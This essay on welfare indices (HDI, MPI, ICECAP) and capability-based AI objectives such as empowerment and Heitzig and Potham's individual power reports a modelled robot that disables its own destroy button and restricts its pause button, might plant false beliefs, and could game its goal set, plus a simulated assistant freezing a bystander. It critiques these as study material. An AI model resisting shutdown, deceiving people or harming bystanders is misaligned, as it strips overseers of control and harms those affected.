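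The cut-off also makes some improvements look larger than they are. If the government gives household 3 electricity and clean water, the household's score falls to 27.8 per cent, below the cut-off, and the MPI drops from 0.450 to 0.353. These two improvements account for less than a third of that drop. The rest comes from no longer counting the household's other deprivations, even though someone in it is still undernourished. An official who wants a lower index therefore has a reason to look for households just above the cut-off, and this kind of gaming becomes a larger problem when a computer can search for them.

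The weights also imply trade-offs between deprivations. The death of a child counts as much as lacking electricity, a decent toilet and a solid floor combined. These trade-offs are at least easier to see than the monetary value the HDI implicitly places on life, since anyone can work them out from the list of weights.

The number of people in multidimensional poverty rose in the 2026 update for the first time since the index began. dpa-AFX's *Number Of People Living In Poverty Has Risen To 1.2 Bln* (2026) gives the total as 1.2 billion people, including 617 million children, in 108 countries, and the increase since the 2025 update as 51.5 million. The 1.2 billion are nearly 19 per cent of the people covered, according to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026). The global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, a fifth of its average yearly rise between 1999 and 2019.

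Part of the increase in poverty comes from population growth. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell while the number rose. In 95 countries without a new survey, the statisticians applied the old poverty rates to newer population estimates, which added nearly 16 million people to the poverty count. Old surveys are common, and UNDP's 2025 technical notes list a 2014 survey as the source for China.

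### What the HDI and the MPI leave unobserved

UNDP accurately calls the Human Development Index a "summary measure of achievements". Its life expectancy and schooling components measure functionings, which are what people actually do and are, while its income component measures a resource. The Multidimensional Poverty Index combines functionings such as nourishment and school attendance with possessions such as a radio or a refrigerator. Neither index measures what people could have done instead.

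The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) classes an adult aged 19 to 70 as undernourished if his body mass index is below 18.5, and its surveys do not record the reason. A man who fasts for religious reasons would count the same as someone who cannot afford food. The index can also miss a lack of opportunity. If a boy has finished six years of school and his parents kept his older sister at home, the household is not counted as deprived in years of schooling, so the sister's lack of schooling does not affect her score.

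For the very poor, achieved functionings are often a reasonable proxy for capability, because few people choose hunger and hardly anyone would choose to lose a child. For children's schooling, Nussbaum requires the functioning itself, not only the opportunity. The proxy gets worse as people become richer and have more options. If someone in a wealthy country leaves education at eighteen, her years of schooling do not show whether she turned down a university place or could not afford one.

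### Asking people about their opportunities

Paul Anand, an economist at the Open University in Britain, tried to find out what opportunities people had by asking them. In 2005 he and his colleagues searched the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same families every year, for questions about what people were able to do. They found too few to cover Nussbaum's list, so they wrote more than sixty of their own and asked them of about a thousand British adults. The questions included how long people expected to live, whether they felt safe walking near their homes after dark, and whether they felt free to decide how to live.

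Many of the answers, from several parts of Nussbaum's list, correlated with life satisfaction. This is some evidence that the capabilities matter to the people who have them. Using these correlations as weights would be a mistake, because a capability that people had learned to live without would get a low weight. Some of the questions were about events, such as whether the person had ever been assaulted, rather than opportunities.

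Health economists usually measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the time a person lives by a score for health. This measure misses much of what social care is for, such as helping an older woman keep running her own household. Joanna Coast and colleagues developed the short ICECAP questionnaires to fill this gap. They interviewed people about what was important in their lives and based the questions on the answers. The adult version has five questions, on stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each offers four statements to choose from, most of them about what the person is able to do or can have. For autonomy, the statements range from being able to be completely independent to being unable to be independent at all.

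To get the weights, Terry Flynn, Coast and others surveyed just over 400 people in the United Kingdom using a technique called best-worst scaling. Each person read descriptions of several imaginary lives, each made up of one statement from each of the five questions. One life might combine a great deal of love and friendship with very little independence and middling answers on the rest. For each life, the person picked the best thing about it and the worst. If people often pick friendship as the best feature even when the life also includes full independence, friendship gets the higher value. A statistical model turns the choices into a value for each of the twenty statements. The researchers then rescaled the values so that a life with the lowest answer to every question scores 0 and one with the highest scores 1.

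No one had to say how many years of life or how much money they would give up for more independence. Because the weights come from members of the public, they are also easier to defend to the people they affect than the HDI's equal weights. But making quick choices between features of imaginary lives is very different from the public reasoning that Sen had in mind.

The score is a sum, so a lot of love can make up for having no independence. Paul Mitchell, Coast and colleagues later borrowed from the Alkire-Foster method to deal with this. They proposed treating the second-highest answer to each question as sufficient and counting only shortfalls below it. Their method is much closer to Nussbaum's thresholds, though the researchers have to justify the level they choose.

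ICECAP also depends on people judging their own opportunities correctly. A woman who has never thought of living apart from her family may answer that she is completely independent. Asking what she is able to do, instead of how happy she is, removes only part of the problem of adaptive preferences. ICECAP also asks about each capability separately, so her answers do not show whether she could have achievement and close friendships at the same time.

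### An index or a dashboard

The other possibility is to publish the indicators separately, as a dashboard. In 2025 the UN secretary-general appointed a group of experts to recommend measures of progress that go beyond gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), proposes 31 indicators. They cover health, work, education, trust in institutions, inequality and the environment, among other things, according to The Tribune's *UN panel urges countries to move beyond GDP*. The group wants governments to use the indicators when they draw up budgets.

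A dashboard shows losses that a single index can hide. UNDP has tried both approaches for the environment. One of its indices multiplies the HDI by a factor for carbon emissions and material use, which lowered China's score for 2023 from 0.797 to 0.644. UNDP warns that the ranking of countries depends on the maximum it sets for these pressures. The 2026 Human Development Report instead introduced a separate index of people's relationship with nature. According to NDTV Profit's *Human Development Stalls At Historic Low As Poorest Nations Fall Further Behind* (2026), countries at the bottom and the top of the human development scale had almost the same average on this index, 0.62 and 0.61, a similarity that a score combining it with the HDI would not show.

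But a dashboard rarely shows which of two countries, or two budgets, is better. With as many as 31 indicators, one country will seldom match or beat another on all of them, so most comparisons still need weights. If nobody publishes weights, each reader supplies his own, and a minister can usually find a few indicators that improved while he was in office. The makers of an index at least have to commit to weights before the results come in. UNDP had published the HDI's formula, so Ravallion could calculate the monetary value it placed on an extra year of life.

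Publishing an index together with its parts avoids some of this. The contributions of the MPI's three dimensions add up exactly to the total. In the example of the four households, health accounts for 29.6 per cent, education for 33.3 per cent and standard of living for 37.1 per cent. A government can use the total to see whether poverty is falling and the parts to decide what to do about it.

A program choosing a budget could similarly keep the indicators separate, discard any plan that pushes people below a threshold, and then discard any that score worse than some other plan under every reasonable set of weights. Several plans will often be left, and the elected council can choose among them and explain its choice to the residents.

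## Maximising the number of goals people can reach

Indices such as the HDI depend on someone deciding which parts of life to measure and how much each should count. Some AI researchers have looked for an objective function that avoids this decision. They want a system to increase how much people can bring about, whatever their goals are.

### Influence measured in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind in 2005 and called it empowerment. They treated the world as a communication channel. A person sends a message by acting, and the state of the world some steps later is the message that arrives. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the definition as

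empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

Here *I* is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over every way she could choose her actions, including at random.

The unit of empowerment is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Someone with four buttons that each open a different door has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone with eight has 3. If every button opens the same door, she has none. If she has two buttons, and each opens its intended door nine times in ten and the other door otherwise, she has about 0.53 bits.

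The formula doesn't include goals, so applying it doesn't require guessing what anyone wants. Because the calculation is hard for long sequences of actions, researchers often use "effective empowerment", which is the same mutual information calculated for the way the person actually behaves, without searching for the maximum.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often offer a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The researchers reasoned that someone typing predictable code has little influence over how the program turns out. An assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

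To train a coding assistant without having people rate its suggestions, the researchers took finished programs and cut each at a random point. A language model estimated the probability of the text after the cut, given the text before it. The researchers then picked the longest stretch after the cut whose probability stayed above a fixed threshold, and trained the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch.

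The information a piece of text carries about the rest of the program cannot exceed the uncertainty about the piece itself, so predictable text has low effective empowerment. But text can have high effective empowerment and still not matter. For example, the name a programmer gives a variable is hard to predict and recurs in every later line that uses the variable, so the choice strongly influences the text without affecting whether the program works.

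In the first test, another language model, Gemma, played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With a small assistant trained by the new method, it solved more than twice as many problems at the first attempt as with the best alternative. Gemma had also written the programs used to train the assistant, so the assistant had been trained to predict the same model it then helped. The method still performed best when a different model played the programmer.

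The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person tried a Python problem alone, then with the trained assistant and with an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (pieces of words).

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
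| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the trained assistant, which is unlikely to be chance. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. People may have preferred the assistant only because it interrupted them less. The simulated test is some evidence against this, because assistants trained to give short suggestions of fixed or random length did worse in it. But neither test measured whether programmers could achieve a wider range of things, which is what empowerment is supposed to mean.

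### From single goals to a person's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear connection with attaining goals. Inspired by the capability approach, for which they cite Sen's *Development as Freedom*, they designed an objective function based on the range of goals that people could attain. They avoid the list of fundamental capabilities that Alex London and Hoda Heidari's rival model needs, because such a list is difficult to compile and would require an AI system to understand much more about what things mean to people.

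Their AI system, which they call a robot, has a model of how the world works and how a person would behave if she had any given goal. A goal is the set of states of the world in which what she wants has come about. The robot has no beliefs about which goal she actually has.

The robot starts by working out C, the person's chance of attaining a particular goal from the present state:

- C = 1 if the goal already holds.
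- C = 0 if the world has reached a final state in which the goal does not hold.
- Otherwise, C = γ × (the average of C over the possible next states), where γ is slightly below 1.

If γ is 0.99, a goal she would reach in three steps with probability 0.8 has C = 0.8 × 0.99³, or about 0.78. The average reflects what she would do, including her mistakes, and how other people would behave. Conversion factors, such as whether she can ride a bicycle, therefore affect C.

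Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of C from axioms, one of which is that C is zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. Several formulas satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

The next step combines the chances for all possible goals into the person's individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum is over goals, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. This formula follows from seven axioms:

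- *Neutrality.* Power depends on how high the chances are, not on which goals they belong to.
- *Improvement.* A better chance of attaining any goal increases power.
- *Independence.* If a goal has the same chance in two situations, it does not affect which of them gives more power.
- *Unreachable goals.* Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing.
- *Reliability.* Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
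- *Delay.* Multiplying every chance by the same discount leaves the ranking of situations unchanged.
- *Additivity.* If a person faces two unconnected situations at once, her power is the sum of her power in each.

The first four axioms imply that the robot should transform each chance in the same way and add up the results. Reliability requires the transformation to curve upwards, delay makes it a power of C, and additivity introduces the logarithm.

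Heitzig and Potham favour an exponent of 2. The table shows how this works for four imaginary students, where the only goals counted are the courses they might take.

| What the student can do | Sum of squared chances | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Choose either of two courses for certain | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Choose either of two colleges, each of which assigns her one of two courses by coin toss | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |
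| Take the one course the state assigns her | 1 | 0 bits |
| Take whichever of four courses she draws in a lottery | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ | −2 bits |

Empowerment would give 1 bit both to the student who chooses her course and to the one who chooses her college, because each makes one choice that affects the result. Individual power separates them, since only one can be sure of getting what she wants. (Under the full theory, the state the world is already in also satisfies some goal, which keeps power from falling below zero.)

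The main argument for an exponent of 2 is symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among four courses has 2 bits, and someone whose course depends entirely on luck has −2. But an exponent of 2 gives choosing a college 0 bits, even though that choice lets the student rule out two courses she would hate. An exponent of 1.5 would give it half a bit. Symmetry is not a moral reason to prefer either score.

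### Adding up people and moments

The robot next combines the power of everyone it affects:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, and ξ is a positive number. Someone with little power adds a large term to the sum, which lowers P, while someone with a lot of power adds almost nothing. The axioms behind the formula ignore people's identities and count every gain in power as an improvement. They also require that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, and that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement.

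This gives special protection to a person's last bit of choice. Suppose that ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If one of them loses her bit, her term alone becomes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and P stays below 0 however much power the robot gives the other person.

The protection weakens as more people gain. If two others also start with 1 bit, raising each to slightly more than 2 bits outweighs her loss. In general, gains to k others starting from 1 bit cannot make up for her loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting her against gains to a million people would take a ξ of about 20.

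Nussbaum's thresholds apply no matter how many others would gain from breaching them, and they specify which opportunities a person must have. A bit of power, however, can come from any choice. A prisoner who may pick one of two library books has one bit of power, and the formula protects it as strongly as a choice between two careers.

The last steps cover time and uncertainty. In the version that is easiest to compute, long-term power is

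L = −log₂ E[ Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ) ]

where Pₜ is the combined power at time t, γᵣ discounts the future, and E averages over the ways things may turn out. Suppose that η is 1 and ignore discounting. Two years at 2 bits give an L of 1, while a year at 4 bits followed by a year at 0 gives about −0.09, so the robot prefers the steady course. The axioms for this step also permit formulas that favour uneven power or take no account of risk. Heitzig and Potham excluded those because they wanted the robot to avoid unevenness and risk, so the final formula depends on their values as well as on the axioms.

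They also don't want the robot to maximise L outright, because L will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. Instead, the robot chooses at random, with better actions more likely. For example, an action worth one bit more than another could be eight times as probable.

### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham worked out how such a robot would behave in several simple situations. One is a robot that has to decide how many options to offer. A system maximising empowerment would offer as many as possible. In their model, people make mistakes, and the chance of picking the intended option from a menu of k is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how careful the person is. With exponent ζ, power is greatest when

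k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

If β is 3 and the exponent is 2, a menu of about 19 options scores highest, at 2.4 bits. A menu of 5 scores 1.8 bits and a menu of 100 scores 1.5. The score falls when the menu gets too long, which is an advantage over a rule that simply counts options. But the person gets what she intended only 53 per cent of the time from the menu of 19, compared with 83 per cent from the menu of 5, and many people would prefer the shorter menu. The formula also does not take into account whether the options are worth having.

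The same allowance for mistakes leads the robot to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and γ is 0.99, the robot asks once before obeying. This raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, because of the delay and the risk that she fails to confirm a correct order.

The most troubling result concerns a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button gives the person one more choice, worth 1 bit, but she loses the robot's help while it is paused and loses it permanently if she destroys it. For most parameter values, the robot disables the button that destroys it, but it usually leaves the pause button working. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without, and the robot keeps the pause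 button enabled only if it expects the probability of her pausing it at each step to be below about 1 in 11.

The calculation doesn't match the paper's formula for combined power. It raises the number of bits to a negative exponent, whereas the formula raises 2 to a negative multiple of the number of bits. Using the formula with ξ and η equal to 1 lowers the limit from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,000. A robot that followed the published objective would therefore be much less likely to let people pause it than the example suggests.

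The robot protects itself only because people depend on it. Even so, it decides whether they can switch it off, and it is most likely to let them do so when it predicts that they won't. In Pettit's view, a freedom that someone else can withdraw at will is not freedom. The objective also assigns 1 bit to the power to shut down a machine, the same value it assigns to a choice between two library books.

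Heitzig and Potham admit that the robot could have other doubtful incentives. It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if true beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. Discouraging people from depending on the robot would require a further adjustment, such as making it plan on the assumption that it may break down. These predictions come from small models, and the whole approach needs to be independently tested for faults.

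### Treating every goal alike

Neutrality means the robot doesn't need a list, but it conflicts with Sen's demand that options be valued. If a person can attain each goal either for certain or not at all, her individual power is the logarithm of the number she can attain, so people are ranked by counting their attainable goals, as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. Suppose a woman can attain eight goals, including seeing a doctor when she is ill. If she loses that one and learns to whistle a tune, her power is still 3 bits, even though she has lost a great deal by her own preferences, which is how Sen would judge it.

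A defender can reply that important things usually affect many goals. If untreated illness would put half of a thousand goals out of the woman's reach, losing the doctor would lower her score by one bit, while the whistling would add almost nothing. With a large enough set of goals, the measure would give extra weight to health, literacy and safety without anyone having to say that they matter. This is a strong reply, and it fits Wolff and De-Shalit's idea of fertile functioning. It works less well for things that people value mainly for their own sake. Closing a small temple may put very few other goals out of reach, however much the temple matters to the people who worship there.

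Neutrality also has an advantage over measures based on satisfaction or desire. The robot counts goals a person might have, whether or not she has them now, so it cannot raise its score by teaching her to want less.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot learns what people are likely to want and gives those goals more weight, so that walking home would count for more than hopping home. But this would bring back the problem of adaptive preferences.

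The objective counts harmful goals too, including a hitman's. It still discourages the robot from helping him, because his victim would lose all power. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to be especially reluctant to provide the means of harming others. That is probably the right result for murder, but it depends entirely on the victim losing options. Someone who secretly reads a neighbour's letters wrongs her even if she can still do everything she could do before.

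### When one goal is described as two

Like a count of options, individual power depends on how finely someone divides what it counts. Suppose a woman can be certain of eating well and of attending college, which gives her 1 bit of power. If the designer replaces "attending college" with "attending in a red coat" and "attending in a blue coat", and she owns both coats, she can reach three goals and her power rises to about 1.58 bits, although nothing in her life has changed.

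How the designer describes the goals can also change what the robot does. Suppose she has an even chance of eating well and an even chance of attending college, and the robot can make one of them certain. With two goals, either choice gives a sum of squared chances of 1 + ¼ = 1.25, so the robot has no reason to prefer one. After the designer splits the college goal in two, securing her place at college gives 1 + 1 + ¼ = 2.25, while securing her food gives 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. The robot now favours college only because the designer split that goal.

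Splitting a goal can also reduce her power. Suppose she is certain to attend, but a coin toss decides which of two identical classrooms she sits in. Treating each classroom as a separate goal replaces one goal she is certain to reach with two that she has an even chance of reaching. The two goals together add only ½ to the sum, while the single goal added 1.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that the set of goals is open to mistakes and manipulation, partly because some goals come in many more variations than others. In an appendix, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to choose the set separately. But someone still has to decide how finely the world model divides states, and a model that records coat colours would have more states than one that doesn't. Heitzig and Potham had warned in an earlier version of their proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization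 of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), that single-state goals would not behave well when someone refined the model.

Robeyns's criterion that no entry on a list should be reducible to another would rule out listing the two coats separately. But applying it requires judging which differences matter to people, and Heitzig and Potham had hoped the robot would not need to make that kind of judgement.

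### What outcomes reveal about goals

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how individual power is related to empowerment. They connect the two through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

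floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from her actions ≤ empowerment

The upper limits hold because her goal can affect the world only through her actions, and her actual behaviour cannot carry more information than the best possible behaviour would. The lower limit needs two further assumptions, that the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies more than one of them. If she usually reaches the goal she pursues, an observer can then usually tell from the outcome which goal it was. For example, if she has two possible goals and a 90 per cent chance of reaching whichever she pursues, the outcome must provide at least 0.53 bits of information about which one she pursued.

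A high value further along the chain does not guarantee a high value earlier in it. In one of two cases that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use to show this, a person has four possible goals and three turns, and an assistant can offer her either of two set-ups. The first is a board of seven switches, none of which affects any of her goals. On each turn she can flip one switch or leave them alone, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets her attain any of the four goals with certainty but gives only about 3.7 bits of empowerment. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore give her the useless switches. Individual power favours the second set-up, which scores 2 bits, because the switches make none of her goals attainable.

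The other case is like a drinks machine with its labels swapped, so that pressing "tea" gives coffee and pressing "coffee" gives tea. An observer who knows about the swap can tell what each person wanted as easily as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits in the paper's example. But the chance of getting the intended drink falls from 90 per cent to zero. The proof assumes that people go on pressing the same buttons, whereas real customers would soon learn to press the other one. The case is more worrying for an interface that people use only once or whose results they see much later.

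The quantities can rank states differently even without such contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states to compare. Every outcome was a possible goal, so nothing resembled the useless switches. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8 per cent of environments. The state with the most goal revelation had the highest floor from individual power in 41.8 per cent of environments.

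They also propose monitoring systems already in use. A company would record how often people achieve the goal they pursue and how many goals an average interaction happens to satisfy, then use both to calculate a lower limit on goal revelation. They warn against rewarding a system for this figure, because that would corrupt it. The figure also needs careful interpretation, since a system that always defeats people's goals still reveals something about those goals.

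Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that the AI model Claude carried out the derivations under an author's direction, but the switches and swapped labels are simple enough to check by hand. They make "no claim" that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself, which is a notable caution because Heitzig helped to design individual power. They say that a robot maximising individual power could game the choice of its own set of goals, a problem they examine in a companion manuscript.

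### People the assistant is not helping

Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own goal squares while an assistant helps the user by moving boxes. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if his effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant acting at random.

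They generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities that the assistant might have. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was worse off.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

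The definition counts even a small loss, so a rate near half might mean only that the assistant was about as likely to help the bystander as to hinder him. The 96 per cent rate is much harder to explain that way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze him to prevent it. The assistant maximising the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated her options, so it had less reason to stop him.

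Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left him there because freeing him never helped the user. In another, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal square. It had no information about his goal and no reason to avoid it.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. They compared it with the user's own assistant in 106 layouts where that assistant had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her goals less often. Heitzig and Potham's formula would also count the bystander, and would give more weight to whichever of the two had less power. The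 formula can help the bystander only if the robot's model includes him and what he can do, which becomes harder as more people share the space.

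## A model of AI assistance that keeps values separate

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) built a model of AI assistance around what a person values, whereas Heitzig and Potham wanted a robot that could help people without understanding what matters to them. London is a philosopher and Heidari a computer scientist, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They point out that roughly half of the frameworks for ethical AI do not mention benefiting anyone, although companies often call their products assistants. Their model sets out what a system must do for a person to count as assisting her.

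London and Heidari object to representing well-being as a single utility number, because this assumes that every part of a life fits on one scale and that there is nothing wrong in principle with making someone trade any part of it for another. They wanted a model without either assumption.

Suppose Edith, who is eighty and lives alone, has begun to forget what is in her cupboards and to lose her place in recipes. She enjoys cooking for friends and values her privacy. A voice assistant could plan her meals, keep a shopping list and read out each step as she cooks. London and Heidari give this kind of help as an example of assistance. But whether a device assists Edith also depends on what else it does and on what she wants.

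### Lives above every threshold

In Sen's model, the ways a person can use her goods already reflect her health and surroundings. London and Heidari give these influences their own vectors. The vector c describes the person, including her strength, eyesight and ability to read. (In Sen's notation, c stood for the properties of goods.) The vector s describes her society, including its roads, its libraries and its customs about who may go out alone. A way of using goods, f, turns her resources x into functionings b = f(x; s, c). Her capability set Q contains every b she can reach.

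When Edith plans her week, she can choose what to buy and how to use it, but not her memory or the bus timetable. Either might change over a longer period. Listing these constraints separately from her choices reminds a designer that a gadget is only one way to help. A better bus service might help Edith as much, and London and Heidari say that choosing between such remedies is always an ethical question.

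They then add thresholds. A function r rates each life on a list of basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, and a vector θ gives the minimum for each. The lives that meet every minimum form a smaller set, which London and Heidari call the person's real freedom:

Q* = { b in Q : r(b) is at least θ in every entry }

Everyone is entitled to a Q* with at least one life in it. Each life in Q* must meet every threshold, so Q* is empty for someone like Ada, who could eat properly all week or attend every class, but not both. The man who fasts still has a life in his Q* because he could eat tomorrow, even though the life he has chosen falls below the nourishment threshold.

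London and Heidari let the thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability might never reach the usual level of, say, control over her environment. Nussbaum instead keeps the same threshold for everyone and lets someone else exercise the capability on the person's behalf. Nussbaum's approach seems safer, because an official who underestimates what a disabled woman could do with help would set her threshold too low, and her shortfall would go unrecorded.

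### Several best lives

Thresholds do not measure how well a life is going for the person living it. In Sen's version, a valuation function gives each life one number. London and Heidari replace it with a function v that gives each life a separate score for each of the person's goals. One life is better than another only if its scores dominate the other's. The set M contains the maximal lives, which are those that no available life dominates, and the model does not select among them.

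The function v represents a person's considered values, which can differ from what she wants at the moment. London and Heidari use a separate function, u, for passing preferences. Following u is harmless when choosing a pencil, but they regard following u against v in an important decision as a breakdown of agency.

The table gives invented scores out of ten for three lives open to Edith. Nutrition, with a threshold of 5, represents the whole list of basic capabilities. Company and privacy are her own goals. London and Heidari use ratings like these only for illustration and do not recommend reducing anyone's life plan to two scales.

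| Edith's life | Nutrition | Company | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and cooks for herself | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Has her son come every day to shop and cook | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Gives up cooking and lives on toast | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Living on toast falls below the nutrition threshold, so Q* contains only the other two lives. These are also her maximal lives, since cooking for herself gives her more privacy and her son's visits give her more company. But the two sets can differ. Some climbers want above all to climb without safety gear, so the life they rank highest may fall below a threshold. London and Heidari see their model's ability to represent this conflict between a person's values and society's interest in her safety as a strength.

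### What an assistant may do, and what counts as a benefit

London and Heidari give two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet:

- *Thresholds.* If the person had a life above all the thresholds before, she must still have one afterwards.
- *Life plans.* For each of her maximal lives, she must still be able to reach a life at least as good by every one of her values.

Meeting both does not guarantee that an interaction is permissible. An interaction is also a meaningful benefit if it does either of the following:

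- *It improves her real freedom.* For every life in Q*, the new Q* has one at least as good in each basic capability, and for some life it has a better one.
- *It advances her life plans.* For every maximal life, she can now reach one at least as good by her own values, and for some maximal life she can reach a better one.

Anything else that only adds to what a person can do is at most a weak benefit. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that lets someone play music without picking up a phone. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power does not make this distinction.

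Suppose Edith's assistant helps her cook and stores everything it hears on the device. She also has friends round more often. Cooking for herself now scores 7 for nutrition, 6 for company and 9 for privacy, and her son can still come if she wants him to. The assistant meets both conditions and advances her life plans because the improved life dominates the old one.

Her son then buys a different model. It sends him a report whenever she goes out or has a visitor, and she cannot turn the reports off. It arranges so many visits that company rises from 5 to 10, while privacy falls from 9 to 5. If the two goals had equal weight, her total would rise from 14 to 15, and a system maximising the total would install the device. The life-plan condition rules it out, because with the device no life open to her offers at least 5 for company and 9 for privacy. If she could turn the reports off, her old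 life would still be open to her and the device would be acceptable.

The condition is so strict that it would also rule out a compulsory device that reduced Edith's privacy by a hundredth of a point and doubled her company. London and Heidari's reason is that choosing among her maximal lives is her prerogative, so a relative who makes the trade for her takes that choice away, however good the trade is.

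This reasoning is harder to accept when other people are involved. Suppose the assistant books Edith the last place at a lunch club, which a neighbour had also hoped to join. If all his maximal lives included the club, he can no longer reach a life as good, so the booking breaks the condition for him. Leaving the place for him would not solve the problem if Edith needed it as much. London and Heidari apply their conditions to anyone a system affects, including people who don't use it, but they leave open whose interests should come first. Their model therefore suits a choice about one person much better than a decision about a city's budget.

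For one person, the two conditions work well together. Taking food away from the man who fasts would not violate the life-plan condition, but it would violate the threshold condition, because he could no longer choose to be nourished. Because the thresholds do not depend on what a person has learned to want, they also protect people with adaptive preferences. Protection is weaker above the thresholds, where the two conditions would allow someone to close a chess club that Edith does not care about now but might have enjoyed next year.

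### Gaps in the formulas

London and Heidari say that the most significant benefits lift people above a threshold they could not reach before, but their formula for real freedom leaves these benefits out. Suppose Edith's memory gets worse and her son moves abroad, so that nothing she can do brings her nutrition up to 5. Her Q* is then empty. An assistant that raised her nutrition to 7 would give her a life above the threshold, but the formula would not count this benefit because it requires an improvement on some life already in Q*.

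If "better" means ordinary dominance, the same formula also counts some useless devices as benefits. In the original table, the life with her son's visits scores 8 for nutrition, and the life in which she cooks for herself scores 6. Both are in Q*, so one of her existing lives is already better than another, and an assistant that did nothing would count as a benefit.

The formula for life plans has a different fault, which is that it can leave out the benefit of a new option. Suppose that an assistant found Edith a suitable lodger, which made possible a life that scores 6 for company and 6 for privacy. Neither of her maximal lives dominates this one, so she might reasonably choose it. But the formula does not count it as a benefit, because it does not dominate either of them. London and Heidari's explanation in words counts a new way to carry out a life plan as a benefit, so the formula is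 probably narrower than they intended.

A few extra clauses would repair these faults, which would hardly mislead a human reader. But a program that applied the formulas literally would give no credit for the help that matters most.

### Whose values guide the choice

London and Heidari also use the model to distinguish assistance from five ways of wronging someone. A helper who assists supports a choice because it matters to the person's own conception of a good life, whereas in the other cases someone else's goals replace the person's own.

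| Relationship | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Someone imposes what he thinks is good for her | Edith's son installs monitoring for her safety, though she cares more about privacy |
| Coercion | Someone threatens to make her worse off unless she complies | He says he will stop helping her if she unplugs it |
| Deception | Someone controls what she knows about her options | He hides how much it records |
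| Exploitation | Someone uses her for material gain | The manufacturer designs it to steer her into purchases she does not need |
| Domination | Someone has the power to make her choose what he wants, whatever she values | A political group controls which news it reads to her |

Paternalism and exploitation are both forms of domination, and coercion and deception are common means to either. Deception fits the model because London and Heidari treat information as a resource. If Edith does not know that she can turn the recording off, she has lost that option, as she would if there were no switch.

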